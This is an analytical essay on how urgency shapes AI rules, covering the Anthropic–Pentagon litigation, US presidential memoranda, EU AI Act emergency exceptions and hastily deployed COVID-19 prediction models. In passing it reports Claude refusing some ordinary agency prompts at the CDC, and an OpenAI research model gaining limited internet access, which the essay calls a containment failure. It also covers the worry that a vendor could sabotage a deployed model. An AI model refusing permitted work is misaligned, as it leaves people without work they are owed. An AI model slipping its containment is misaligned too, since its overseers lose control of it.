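The two courts were partly concerned with different dangers. Lin mostly addressed the claim that Anthropic could intervene in a running system. Katsas worried about refusals that Anthropic had trained into the model, which can occur without anyone intervening. Such refusals could make a mission fail, but testers can look for them before deployment by giving the model the kinds of tasks it will face. The majority's fear is therefore also a reason to test thoroughly.

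The courts also differed in how far they trusted the executive. Lin wanted evidence that the feared sabotage was possible, while the majority left more of the judgement to Hegseth, much as Posner and Vermeule recommend.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

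### The presidential memorandum of June

While the lawsuits were under way, Trump extended the policy to all the national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden administration memorandum and required agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". It also set a general rule on the issue in dispute with Anthropic. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

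In other ways it is more cautious than Hegseth's memorandum. Trump required AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. That is close to the meaning of alignment, which Hegseth had been willing to compromise on five months earlier. Trump also told Hegseth to bring the department's policies into line. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods, but they may classify the methods, which would prevent outsiders from judging how demanding they are.

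The only expiry date in the memorandum applies to waivers for companies that have broken the policy. An agency head may keep working with such a company if national security requires it, but each waiver can last no longer than a year, and the agency head must report it to the White House within 30 days. Continuing to use the company after the waiver expires requires a new decision, but the memorandum has no such requirement for continuing to accelerate AI. Trump ordered annual reviews of agency guidance and of the autonomous weapons directive, but he set no end date for either.

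In their paired essays, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz both find the memo more careful than its language of speed suggests. Horowitz, who ran the autonomous weapons survey and later worked at the Pentagon, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change, but questions whether anyone will trust this White House to carry out the parts on accountability. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that Trump left open who decides which uses are lawful, and wants Congress to decide. The privacy organisation EPIC is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It thinks Trump merely "pays lip service" to civil liberties.

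### Is falling behind the larger risk?

The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* summarises a debate in which Harvard students argued assigned sides. The team defending the strategy said that technological inferiority was the most dangerous outcome and that being first was the best deterrent. It argued that the United States could not wait for Congress to work out proper legislation, and that an imperfect strategy now was better than a perfect one later.

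Their opponents agreed that fast development was crucial but denied that speed alone would provide security. They argued that the military would still need clear requirements, legal authority and secure supply chains, and that there might not be enough energy and computing power to keep up the pace. Wider access to powerful models could also help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. These opponents were questioning r, the share of the feared loss that faster adoption would prevent.

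Hegseth's side has a good reply for many everyday systems. Staff who spend another three months with an older, less capable model while a new one is tested are not necessarily safer. Some flaws also appear only in use, which is why the Department of War memorandum calls for operators to give feedback "within days not years". This argument works when a mistake is easy to notice and reverse, but it is much less persuasive for targeting.

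The defenders in the Harvard debate also argued that an AI company should have no veto over how its product is used, since manufacturers of artillery and rifles have none. Thayer (2026), a fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief supporting the government, makes a similar complaint in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* about suppliers who reserve control over lawful military uses. Even the other team thought that the military, not AI companies, should be responsible for building the law of war into these systems. But Amodei told the department, in part, that the product was not fit for a particular job, and a rifle manufacturer might well say the same.

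In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Abou-Elias and Hartung argue from history that the military overrates what new technology will do for it. In Vietnam, American generals expected sensors and electronics to transform the battlefield, but the Viet Cong defeated these systems with fairly simple countermeasures. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target. Government auditors found that the coalition had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target destroyed. These examples are good reasons to ask for evidence of what AI will do for the military, but they do not show that AI will also disappoint, because Abou-Elias and Hartung picked technologies that fell short, and a fair count would include the ones that worked.

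Hegseth ordered metrics for deployment speed and "mission impact", and said that funding would depend mainly on mission impact and on how much people used each system. Critics are therefore only partly right to object that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it deploys AI and not by how well the AI performs. Usage is a poor guide to performance, though, because Hegseth also ordered a funding review of any exercise that does not make meaningful use of AI, so commanders may use a tool to protect their budgets.

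There is little public evidence on how the fielded systems have performed. The military has confirmed using AI tools in the conflict with Iran, with humans making the final decisions. Anthropic's head of public sector testified that government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions, and Hegseth himself praised its "exquisite capabilities". The clearest failure in Lin's account happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Praise from customers is weak evidence, and none of these accounts gives an error rate or compares Claude with the methods it replaced.

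### When urgency holds AI back

In June 2026 Trump also signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which AI companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so its legal basis is the companies' consent. The 30-day limit applies to how early the government sees each model, not to how long the framework lasts. If military testers shared that access, they could have up to 60 days with a new model before Hegseth's deployment deadline, which would ease one of the worst features of the January policy.

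On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technology may go to foreign countries and users, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Such controls normally last until officials lift them, so the company had no expiry date to rely on.

OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes these events and concludes that the United States now licenses advanced models in practice. That seems fair, because a company that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request.

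OpenAI needed no legal authority to pause its own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. In a second, broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

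OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the stricter controls the company kept after the 11-day pause. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before staff can use it outside research and another before release. The pause led to lasting precautions, whereas many earlier short-lived measures under emergency law led to a lasting increase in power.

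### What else explains these decisions

The clearest evidence that urgency changed an outcome is a ruling on 8 April, when the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. The judges gave the war as a reason. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict".

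Urgency explains less about how the dispute began. The department was demanding unrestricted use months before Hegseth issued his memorandum. He put the memorandum's "any lawful use" clause under a heading about "Utopian Idealism", next to an attack on diversity policies, rather than in the passages about speed. Hegseth wanted suppliers to stop setting limits on the military, and he probably would have wanted that even without an AI race.

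Lin thought the government's motive was to make an example of a critic. Officials' later actions make it unlikely that they feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here". In April, senior White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it.

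The D.C. Circuit majority concluded instead that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. That would explain why the department stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed him to do that.

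Commercial interests were also involved. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The company had a reputation for safety to protect, but it estimated that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone, so publicity is unlikely to have been its main reason for refusing.

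The June withdrawal is harder to judge. The administration was already in court against Anthropic, so punishment is a plausible motive. The request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about powerful models, although Anthropic received an order rather than a request. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that officials would not disclose how the framework operates. Lin could compare the government's claims about sabotage with the record it had to file in court, but nobody outside the government can yet make a similar comparison for the framework.

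OpenAI's September pause has the most direct link to a danger, since it followed an actual containment failure rather than a forecast of one. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to pause, because a worse incident could have driven away customers or brought stricter regulation. But in the race model, a company that adds precautions when its rivals don't falls behind them, and OpenAI accepted that disadvantage for 11 days.

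## Which checks do AI rules let officials skip in an emergency?

Hegseth and Trump issued new orders to speed up military AI, but officials often don't need new orders because existing rules contain exceptions for emergencies. Some exceptions postpone a check, for example by letting police act immediately and go before a judge the next day, while others cancel it. Most exceptions in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, postpone checks, while most in the American rules cancel them.

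### Live face recognition in the European Union

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist while they are still nearby. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned police from using it in public places except for three aims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists them as finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions, however urgent the case. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act*, a campaigners' guide, points out that countries can also choose to allow no exceptions.

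Where a national law exists, a court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an urgent case, police can start without approval if they ask for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. Under the European Commission's *Recital 35*, part of the Act's preamble, a case is urgent only if it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get approval first, so a slow court would not be enough.

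Police must still have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written study of whom the system could harm and how, so a force that has never prepared for the technology can't lawfully start using it during an attack. Police can search only for specific people, within limits of place and time, and can't arrest someone based on a match alone. They may delay registering the system in an EU database, though the public can't see police entries there.

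The 24-hour limit applies to the request, but the Act sets no deadline for the judge's decision. If the judge does nothing, the cameras can stay on, whereas a sunset clause would end their use unless someone renewed it.

Sweden is one of the countries that have passed a law on police use of real-time facial recognition. Gang shootings there had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 over three years, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The law, *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), took effect on 1 July 2026. A permit lasts at most one month, but the law has no end date. The committee report in the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, records four reservations from the Left, Centre and Green parties.

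### From the first camera to the judge's refusal

Suppose a man attacks a Christmas market in Stockholm at 6 p.m. on a Saturday, kills several people and runs towards the central station. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give a similar attack as an example of when police may use live face recognition, including at stations where the attacker's train might arrive.

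By 7 p.m. the police have a picture of him from a security camera. They decide that waiting for a court would be dangerous, which is the Swedish test for an urgent start, and switch on the system at the station. The 24 hours begin when the software first compares a face with the watchlist, so they have until 7 p.m. on Sunday to make sure an application is filed. They must also record why they started without a permit.

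The commander then wrongly adds 300 people with outstanding warrants to the watchlist and extends the search to every metro station in the city. Swedish law allows a search for a particular person, in an area no larger than absolutely necessary. The Commission's guidelines also rule out scanning a festival crowd in the hope of finding wanted people.

Because the police are investigating a crime, a prosecutor must take the application to a court. If they were only trying to prevent a second attack, a prosecutor could approve the search. Letting prosecutors give that approval may be a weakness in the Swedish law. The guidelines cite a ruling in which the EU's top court held that a prosecutor involved in an investigation was not independent enough to authorise access to data, and suggest that the same may apply to prosecutors who supervise police use of face recognition.

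The prosecutor applies at 10 a.m. on Sunday, and the judge refuses at 3 p.m. because the search is too broad. By then the system has been running for 20 hours. The police must switch it off immediately and erase what it produced, which the Commission interprets to include the captured faces, the numerical templates made from them, the technical data and every match. They must also delete the watchlist if they built it specifically for this search, but they can keep the warrant records it was based on.

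The police can also keep footage that the station's ordinary cameras recorded lawfully under other rules. The ban on live face recognition does not cover searching that footage later, although EDRi argues that police need an updated national law for that as well. If the prosecutor appeals, the guidelines would let a trustee hold the data until a final decision, whereas the Swedish law mentions only erasure. The police normally could not access the data while the trustee held it.

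Police can benefit from an overbroad search even after a judge has rejected it. Suppose a match at 11 p.m. on Saturday led officers to one of the 300, and they confirmed his identity and arrested him. Erasing the match would not free him, because the outstanding warrant would still justify holding him. Neither Article 5 nor the Swedish law requires courts to exclude evidence that police found by following a match they later had to delete, so whether a court could use it would depend on ordinary rules of evidence.

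Even if the police had caught the attacker at midnight and turned the system off, the prosecutor would still have had to report the use, and the judge would have decided whether it had been justified. The police must normally notify the people they identified or located once doing so no longer endangers the investigation, but they have no duty to notify the thousands of passers-by whose faces they scanned.

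### Using a high-risk system before its assessment

Under the AI Act, companies can sell some high-risk systems, such as those used in policing or hiring, only after a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Article 46* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) makes an exception for public security, life and health, the environment, and key industry and infrastructure. In these cases, a national regulator can let a supplier or public body start using a system in that country while the assessment continues. The approval must be for a limited period, but the Act sets no maximum.

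The regulator must also conclude that the system complies with the requirements. This condition is odd because the unfinished assessment is meant to establish compliance. A strict regulator could rarely grant an exception, while a lenient one could treat the conclusion as a formality. Other member states and the Commission have 15 days to object. If the Commission finds the approval unjustified, the regulator must withdraw it.

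Police and civil protection services facing an urgent public security need or an imminent threat to life can start using the system before the regulator has approved it. They must request approval "without undue delay", during or after the use, but there is no 24-hour limit. If the regulator refuses, they must stop and discard the "results and outputs". Article 46 lacks Article 5's further requirement to delete "all the data", so they may be able to keep the images or records they fed into the system.

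In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act. It did not change either emergency exception, but it delayed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

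The emergency exemption in Article 46 was not among the delayed provisions, so it has applied since August 2026, although almost none of the requirements it covers were in force then. A police force does not need an emergency to use an unassessed system today. If the supplier puts the system on the market before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

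The delay also weakens the safeguards on live face recognition. The postponed rules include the requirement that two trained people confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, and the requirement for automatic logs from which a judge could tell when the 24 hours began. The ban on decisions based only on a match already applies, so the Stockholm police would have to check the match, but the Act would not yet require two people to do it.

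### Waivers in the United States

For most civilian agencies, the main rules are in Memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) dates it to 3 April 2025. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies must test such systems before deployment, monitor them and keep them under human oversight, and that they had 365 days to document that they were doing so. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must offer people affected by a decision a remedy or appeal, and must pause or stop any use that doesn't meet the minimum practices.

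An agency's chief AI officer, who is also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI, can waive any of these practices for a particular system. The officer doesn't need an emergency to do this, but must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish it with a justification. No judge or outside regulator has to agree, and the waiver has no fixed end date.

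The memo does not cover national security systems. For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to review a new system before development begins and again before troops receive it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", but not the separate legal review, and the directive sets no time limit on the waiver. It still requires someone outside the programme to decide before the weapon is fielded. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board could offer a quicker way to bypass the senior review.

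Federal purchasing law's exception for "unusual and compelling urgency" lets an agency buy without full and open competition if delay would seriously injure the government. The agency must still approach as many suppliers as practicable and justify the decision in writing, although it can write the justification after signing the contract. Poor planning does not count as urgency. The contract can last only long enough to meet the urgent need and arrange a competitive replacement, and no more than one year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances.

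This exception lets officials skip competition among suppliers rather than safety testing. But competition can show that a rival's product works better, and an agency that spends a year building its work around one supplier's software may find it hard to switch.

| Exception | Who can use it | Check skipped or delayed | What still applies | Time limit | If approval is refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
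| Live face recognition (AI Act, Article 5) | Police, under a national law | Approval before use | Impact assessment, specific target, further checks on a match | Request within 24 hours; no deadline for the decision | Stop and delete all data and results |
| High-risk system before assessment (AI Act, Article 46) | Suppliers and public bodies, with a regulator's approval | Completed conformity assessment | Regulator must find that the system complies | "Limited period", no maximum | Use cannot begin |
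| Urgent start under Article 46 | Police and civil protection | Regulator's prior approval as well | Request "without undue delay" | No set number of hours | Stop and discard results |
| M-25-21 waiver | Agency's chief AI officer | Testing, monitoring or another minimum practice | Written reasons, report to OMB, publication | None | No outside approval needed |
| Directive 3000.09 waiver | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Legal review | None | Senior review goes ahead |
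| Urgent procurement | Purchasing agency | Full and open competition | Written reasons, as many suppliers as practicable | Normally one year at most | A supplier's successful protest can reopen the purchase |

### What is known about their use

There is little public evidence on how often officials use any of these exceptions, though Sweden should eventually provide some. *Förordning om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026) requires the police to notify the national privacy authority of every use. Under the AI Act, national authorities must report the number and outcomes of requests for approval to the Commission each year, and the Commission must publish combined figures. A high refusal rate for urgent starts would suggest that police were using the exception too broadly. By December 2026 the Swedish law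 had been in force for only five months, too short for an annual figure.

A regulator that grants an Article 46 exception must inform the Commission and the other member states, but can leave out sensitive details of police operations. The article does not require anyone to tell the public.

M-25-21 requires more openness, since agencies must publish each waiver with its justification. No government-wide total seems to be available, and one would be hard to interpret, because an agency with no waivers might be following every rule or might have classed few of its systems as high-impact. There also seems to be no public count of waivers under Directive 3000.09. For urgent purchases, agencies normally have to post their justification within 30 days of awarding the contract, so outsiders can at least examine individual cases.

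### The case for an exception, and the case against

If a rule has no exception, officials who believe lives are at stake will probably break it. They then have a reason to hide what they did, and nobody has a procedure for stopping them the next day. Article 5 lets the police act lawfully if they keep a record and submit to a judge's review. In the Stockholm example, the attacker could be on a train within minutes, so even a fast court might be too slow.

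That argument is much weaker for M-25-21. An agency that wants to skip testing before it deploys a benefits or hiring system rarely has only minutes to decide. A waiver makes sense if following a rule would make people less safe, but someone outside the agency could usually check that claim first. An impatient official could also call almost any delay an "unacceptable impediment."

Critics of the European exceptions fear that police will use them routinely. In 2023 the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office warned that police face recognition would "become the rule and not the exception" unless the European Parliament resisted, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*. A contributor to the legal blog Verfassungsblog objects that the Act lets police search for a "targeted" person, a vague term that could include people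 who are not formally suspects. There are no usage figures yet to test either prediction.

A more immediate concern is that police can install cameras capable of live face recognition without approval. Under the Commission's guidelines, they need approval only for each use. A city preparing for a rare attack may therefore fit such cameras throughout its main station and leave them there all year. If parliament later repealed the exception, the cameras would still be in place.

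Some agencies may not need an urgency exception, because the AI Act does not cover national security. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* attributes this exemption partly to secret lobbying by France and other governments. A security service that can describe a search as national security work may avoid the 24-hour rule.

A judge who reviews a search the next day also knows how it turned out. If the police caught the attacker, it takes some courage to rule that they should not have searched for him that way. Courts could avoid much of this problem by keeping a judge on call who can answer within the hour. Police could then seldom show that prior approval was impossible, and judges would make most decisions before anyone knew the result.

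## How well did AI tools rushed out in the COVID-19 pandemic work?

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a past test of how haste affects the quality of AI. The danger was real, and hundreds of research teams and many hospitals responded quickly. Other researchers later checked much of the work and found most of the models they checked unreliable. One widely used hospital tool turned out to be reasonably accurate, but the hospitals that adopted it in March 2020 had no way of knowing that.

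### Hundreds of models, few of them sound

Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) updated their review, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, as new work appeared. By 7 April 2020, less than four weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, they had found 66 models for diagnosing COVID-19, predicting how ill a patient would become or identifying people at risk. They recommended none of the models and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the data or methods had probably made the model look better than it was, or that the report was too vague to tell.

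The final version covers research up to February 2021 and focuses on prognosis, because ordinary tests for the virus had become widely available. It assesses 381 new prognostic models and 225 attempts to validate existing ones on other patients. Wynants and colleagues rated 545 of these 606 entries (90%) at high risk of bias and only 29 at low risk, seven of which were new models.

The most common fault was too little data. Half the models were built on data from 414 patients or fewer, and typically only about 74 of the patients had the outcome the model was meant to predict. With so few cases, a model easily picks up coincidences rather than real patterns. Even so, developers had released about two in five new models as web calculators, charts or other tools that doctors could use straight away.

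Haste explains only part of this. In a quarter of the 606 entries, the reviewers found nothing wrong with the patients, predictors or outcome, and said a better statistical analysis would have avoided the problems. Such an analysis would probably have taken days or weeks rather than months. The review has no comparison group of pre-pandemic models, and it describes small samples as a well-known problem in the field, so some of these models might have been just as bad without an emergency.

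Several of the sound models built on earlier work. The PRIEST score, for patients arriving at emergency departments, and Carr's model, for patients already admitted, both extended NEWS2, a score based on measurements such as breathing rate and blood pressure. Wynants and colleagues point out that updating an existing model takes less data than building a new one and usually gives more reliable predictions.

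### How a model can score well without detecting the disease

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed AI that reads chest X-rays and CT scans. It found 415 relevant papers among 2,212 search results, assessed 61 in detail and concluded that none of their models was fit for clinical use. The version published in 2021 kept 62 papers and reached the same conclusion, according to the University of Cambridge. The review excluded 258 papers, mainly because they described their methods too poorly for anyone to reproduce them. Some of those papers may have contained good models, but a hospital couldn't have identified them from the papers.

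To train software to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays, a team might take images of COVID-19 patients, mostly adults, from one public collection and images of ordinary pneumonia from another. In 16 of the 61 papers, the second collection consisted of children aged one to five. Software trained on such images learns to tell adults from children, because that is the easiest way to separate the two groups. The team then reports excellent accuracy on images held back from the same two collections, but the software's shortcut is useless on an adult ward.

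Matching the patients' ages would not remove every shortcut. Very sick patients often can't stand, so radiographers X-ray them from the front rather than the back, and software can learn to associate the view with severe disease. Hospitals also use different scanners and image formats. Roberts and colleagues cite an experiment that removed the lungs from the images. Software could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUROC between 0.92 and almost 1. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For detecting COVID-19 from the images without lungs, the software's AUROC was 0.68.

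Duplicated images create a different problem. Anyone could upload to many of the public collections, and people merged collections into new ones under new names. The reviewers call these "Frankenstein datasets". One such dataset combined several others, and its creators did not notice that one of these already contained another. A team that trains its software on one collection and tests it on a second may therefore be testing on images it also used for training.

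Testing a model on patients from another hospital exposes many of these faults, because the shortcuts usually stop working there. Of the 61 papers, 47 reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an outside test, but one of those tests included images the team had used for training.

Roberts and colleagues say many teams used data with obvious biases because of the urgency of the pandemic. That seems plausible for 2020, when few hospitals had large, well-labelled collections of COVID-19 scans. Urgency is a less convincing reason for leaving out the patients' ages.

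### The Epic Deterioration Index

A bad model published in a journal can harm patients only if someone uses it. The best-documented case of hurried use is the Deterioration Index, a score from 0 to 100 sold by Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records. It combines age, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate which hospital patients are about to get worse. Epic built it before the pandemic for patients in general.

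In March 2020 Michigan Medicine had 1,000 beds and expected three times that many patients even in the best case. It was preparing a field hospital in an indoor running track and needed to decide which patients could safely go there. Reuter's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* reports that two weeks before the planned opening, the hospital's leaders chose the Epic index as the best option available, although no peer-reviewed research showed how well it worked.

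Other hospitals made the same choice. KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020) summarised an April report that dozens were using the index on COVID-19 patients while many were still struggling to validate it. Hospitals would normally have tried it on hundreds of patients and adjusted it first. In May, Epic (2020) announced that 21 organisations were using the index for more than 16,000 COVID-19 patients and that it was effective. As evidence, the company said that in over 40% of cases where a patient at one health system needed a ventilator, the index had shown a high risk more than three hours in advance. It may therefore have given no such warning in more than half of those cases.

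Michigan's researchers tested the index on 392 COVID-19 hospital stays between March and May and published the results as *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Its AUROC was a respectable 0.79. A patient whose score reached 68.8 had a 74% chance of needing intensive care or a ventilator, or dying. But only 39% of the 103 patients who deteriorated ever reached that score, so an alarm set at that level would have missed more than 60 of them.

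Using the score for the field hospital depended on whether a low score meant that a patient was safe. Among patients who stayed below a low threshold during their first two days, about 90% did not later deteriorate. Karandeep Singh, who chaired the committee overseeing such tools at Michigan Medicine, told Reuter that this was not enough to base a decision on, because one patient in ten could have needed intensive care in a building without it. The hospital considered using the threshold if it had too many patients for its beds, but that never happened. Meanwhile, its rapid response teams used the score to help decide whom to check on.

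Michigan treated two uses of one tool differently because a flaw would do more harm in one than in the other (D in the break-even formula). An unnecessary nurse visit wastes a few minutes, but sending the wrong patient to a field hospital at a running track could be fatal. The hospital could therefore start using the index to guide nurse visits at once, and test it before deciding whether to use it for transfers.

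### Was the gamble on Epic a good one?

Later studies of the Deterioration Index were fairly favorable. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined seven studies covering about 543,000 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.80 in Epic's own figures. The AUROC was almost the same in two groups of COVID-19 patients at Michigan, but only 0.63 in a third group of 500 patients elsewhere.

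Epic's sepsis model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse than the Deterioration Index. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but outside studies put it at 0.65. At one hospital it was 0.54, barely better than chance. A hospital that accepted Epic's figures without checking them would have been roughly right about the Deterioration Index but badly wrong about the sepsis model. The Deterioration Index's good result was partly luck, and does not show that hospitals can safely skip this check.

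An average can also hide failures that matter on a ward. In *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million scores from 13,737 patients. The index performed acceptably when they counted each score separately but poorly when they counted each hospital stay once, and it performed worse for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. Their study is not among the seven that Patel and colleagues pooled.

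Hospitals might also have had better options. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a rival model, PICTURE, scored 0.85 on 607 COVID-19 hospital stays, against 0.80 for Epic's index. But PICTURE's developers ran that comparison themselves, so it deserves some of the same caution as Epic's announcement.

Not every hospital used AI tools during the pandemic. Reuter contacted 80 hospitals, and 12 of the 26 that replied said they had used machine learning or automated decision tools. Duke Health chose not to, partly because a model that suited last month's conditions might not suit next month's. Stanford built its own model and spent several months testing it on data from two health systems, then shelved it when cases fell. Stanford's experience is a good argument for speed, since careful testing can outlast the emergency, but it is also a reason to have tested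 tools ready beforehand.

### What an emergency authorisation requires

Most of the outside tools in Reuter's survey had gone through no regulatory review, because US law exempts much of the software that advises doctors. Hospitals didn't need an emergency exception to use them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant emergency use authorisation to products that do need permission.

Normally, the maker of a new high-risk device must give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, while many lower-risk devices need only be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In an emergency, FDA can authorise a product if it is reasonable to believe that it *may* be effective, its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, and there is no adequate, approved and available alternative. The Secretary of Health and Human Services must first declare that an emergency, or a serious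 potential for one, justifies such authorisations.

Emergency authorisation has a lower standard than full approval, but in March 2020 the FDA let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without even that. Companies only had to validate the tests themselves and notify the agency. Inaccurate tests soon reached the market, and in May the FDA began requiring commercial manufacturers to apply for authorisation and submit evidence of accuracy.

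Small error rates matter a lot for such tests. Suppose 50 people in a town of 1,000 have had the virus, and a test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test will give 45 correct positive results and about 48 false ones. More than half the people who test positive could take risks because they wrongly believe they have some immunity.

FDA can revoke an emergency authorisation to protect public health, and has done so. In September 2020 it replaced a blanket authorisation for infusion pumps with individual ones, according to FDA's *Historical Information about Device Emergency Use Authorizations*. Deswal (2024), in *FDA revokes EUA for Cue Health's Covid-19 tests*, reports that FDA revoked the authorisations for two virus tests after Cue Health made unauthorised changes that left them less reliable. Manufacturers of authorised COVID-19 devices must also report harmful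 events. These duties did not apply to the models that hospitals adopted outside FDA's control, so a product on the emergency route could face closer supervision than one that needed no permission.

### What became of the AI devices

Few AI devices took this route. FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*, archived in August 2023, lists four that used AI:

| Device | Authorised | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
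| CLEW | May 2020 | Predicting which patients will deteriorate |
| COViage | September 2020 | The same, for adults in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 |
| Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor | March 2021 | Screening people for signs associated with infection |
| Anumana ELEFT | March 2023 | Screening for a weakly pumping heart |

The Tiger Tech monitor used light to measure blood flow and machine learning to interpret the signal. BioWorld described it as a way to screen people at mass gatherings. It could not diagnose COVID-19, and one of the conditions it checked for was blood that clots too easily, which can also have other causes. ELEFT received authorisation three years into the pandemic and less than two months before the public health emergency ended. By then it was much harder to argue that there was no time for an ordinary review.

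The authorisations outlasted the public health emergency, which expired on 11 May 2023. FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* explains that they depend on a separate declaration under a different statute. That declaration had no automatic end, so ending it required a decision. On 29 June 2026 the Secretary determined that the circumstances no longer justified emergency use. The device authorisations will end on 26 December 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency expired.

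Even then, some products can stay on sale. FDA does not intend to object if the manufacturer has applied for ordinary permission, FDA accepted the application for review before the deadline, and FDA has not made a final decision. This policy resembles a savings clause and gives companies a good reason to produce the evidence they skipped in the emergency. The makers of CLEW and ELEFT had already won ordinary clearance for their technology, in 2021 and 2023. A device whose maker has not applied loses its legal basis, although hospitals may have stopped using it long before.

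### Speed with a proper test

Almost all the evidence on these tools concerns accuracy. A tool can accurately predict that a patient will deteriorate and still save no lives, because nurses had already noticed or doctors had no better treatment to offer. The break-even formula uses r, the share of the loss that the technology prevents, which accuracy measures such as AUROC do not capture. The most direct way to estimate r is to randomly assign patients to care with or without the tool and compare death rates.

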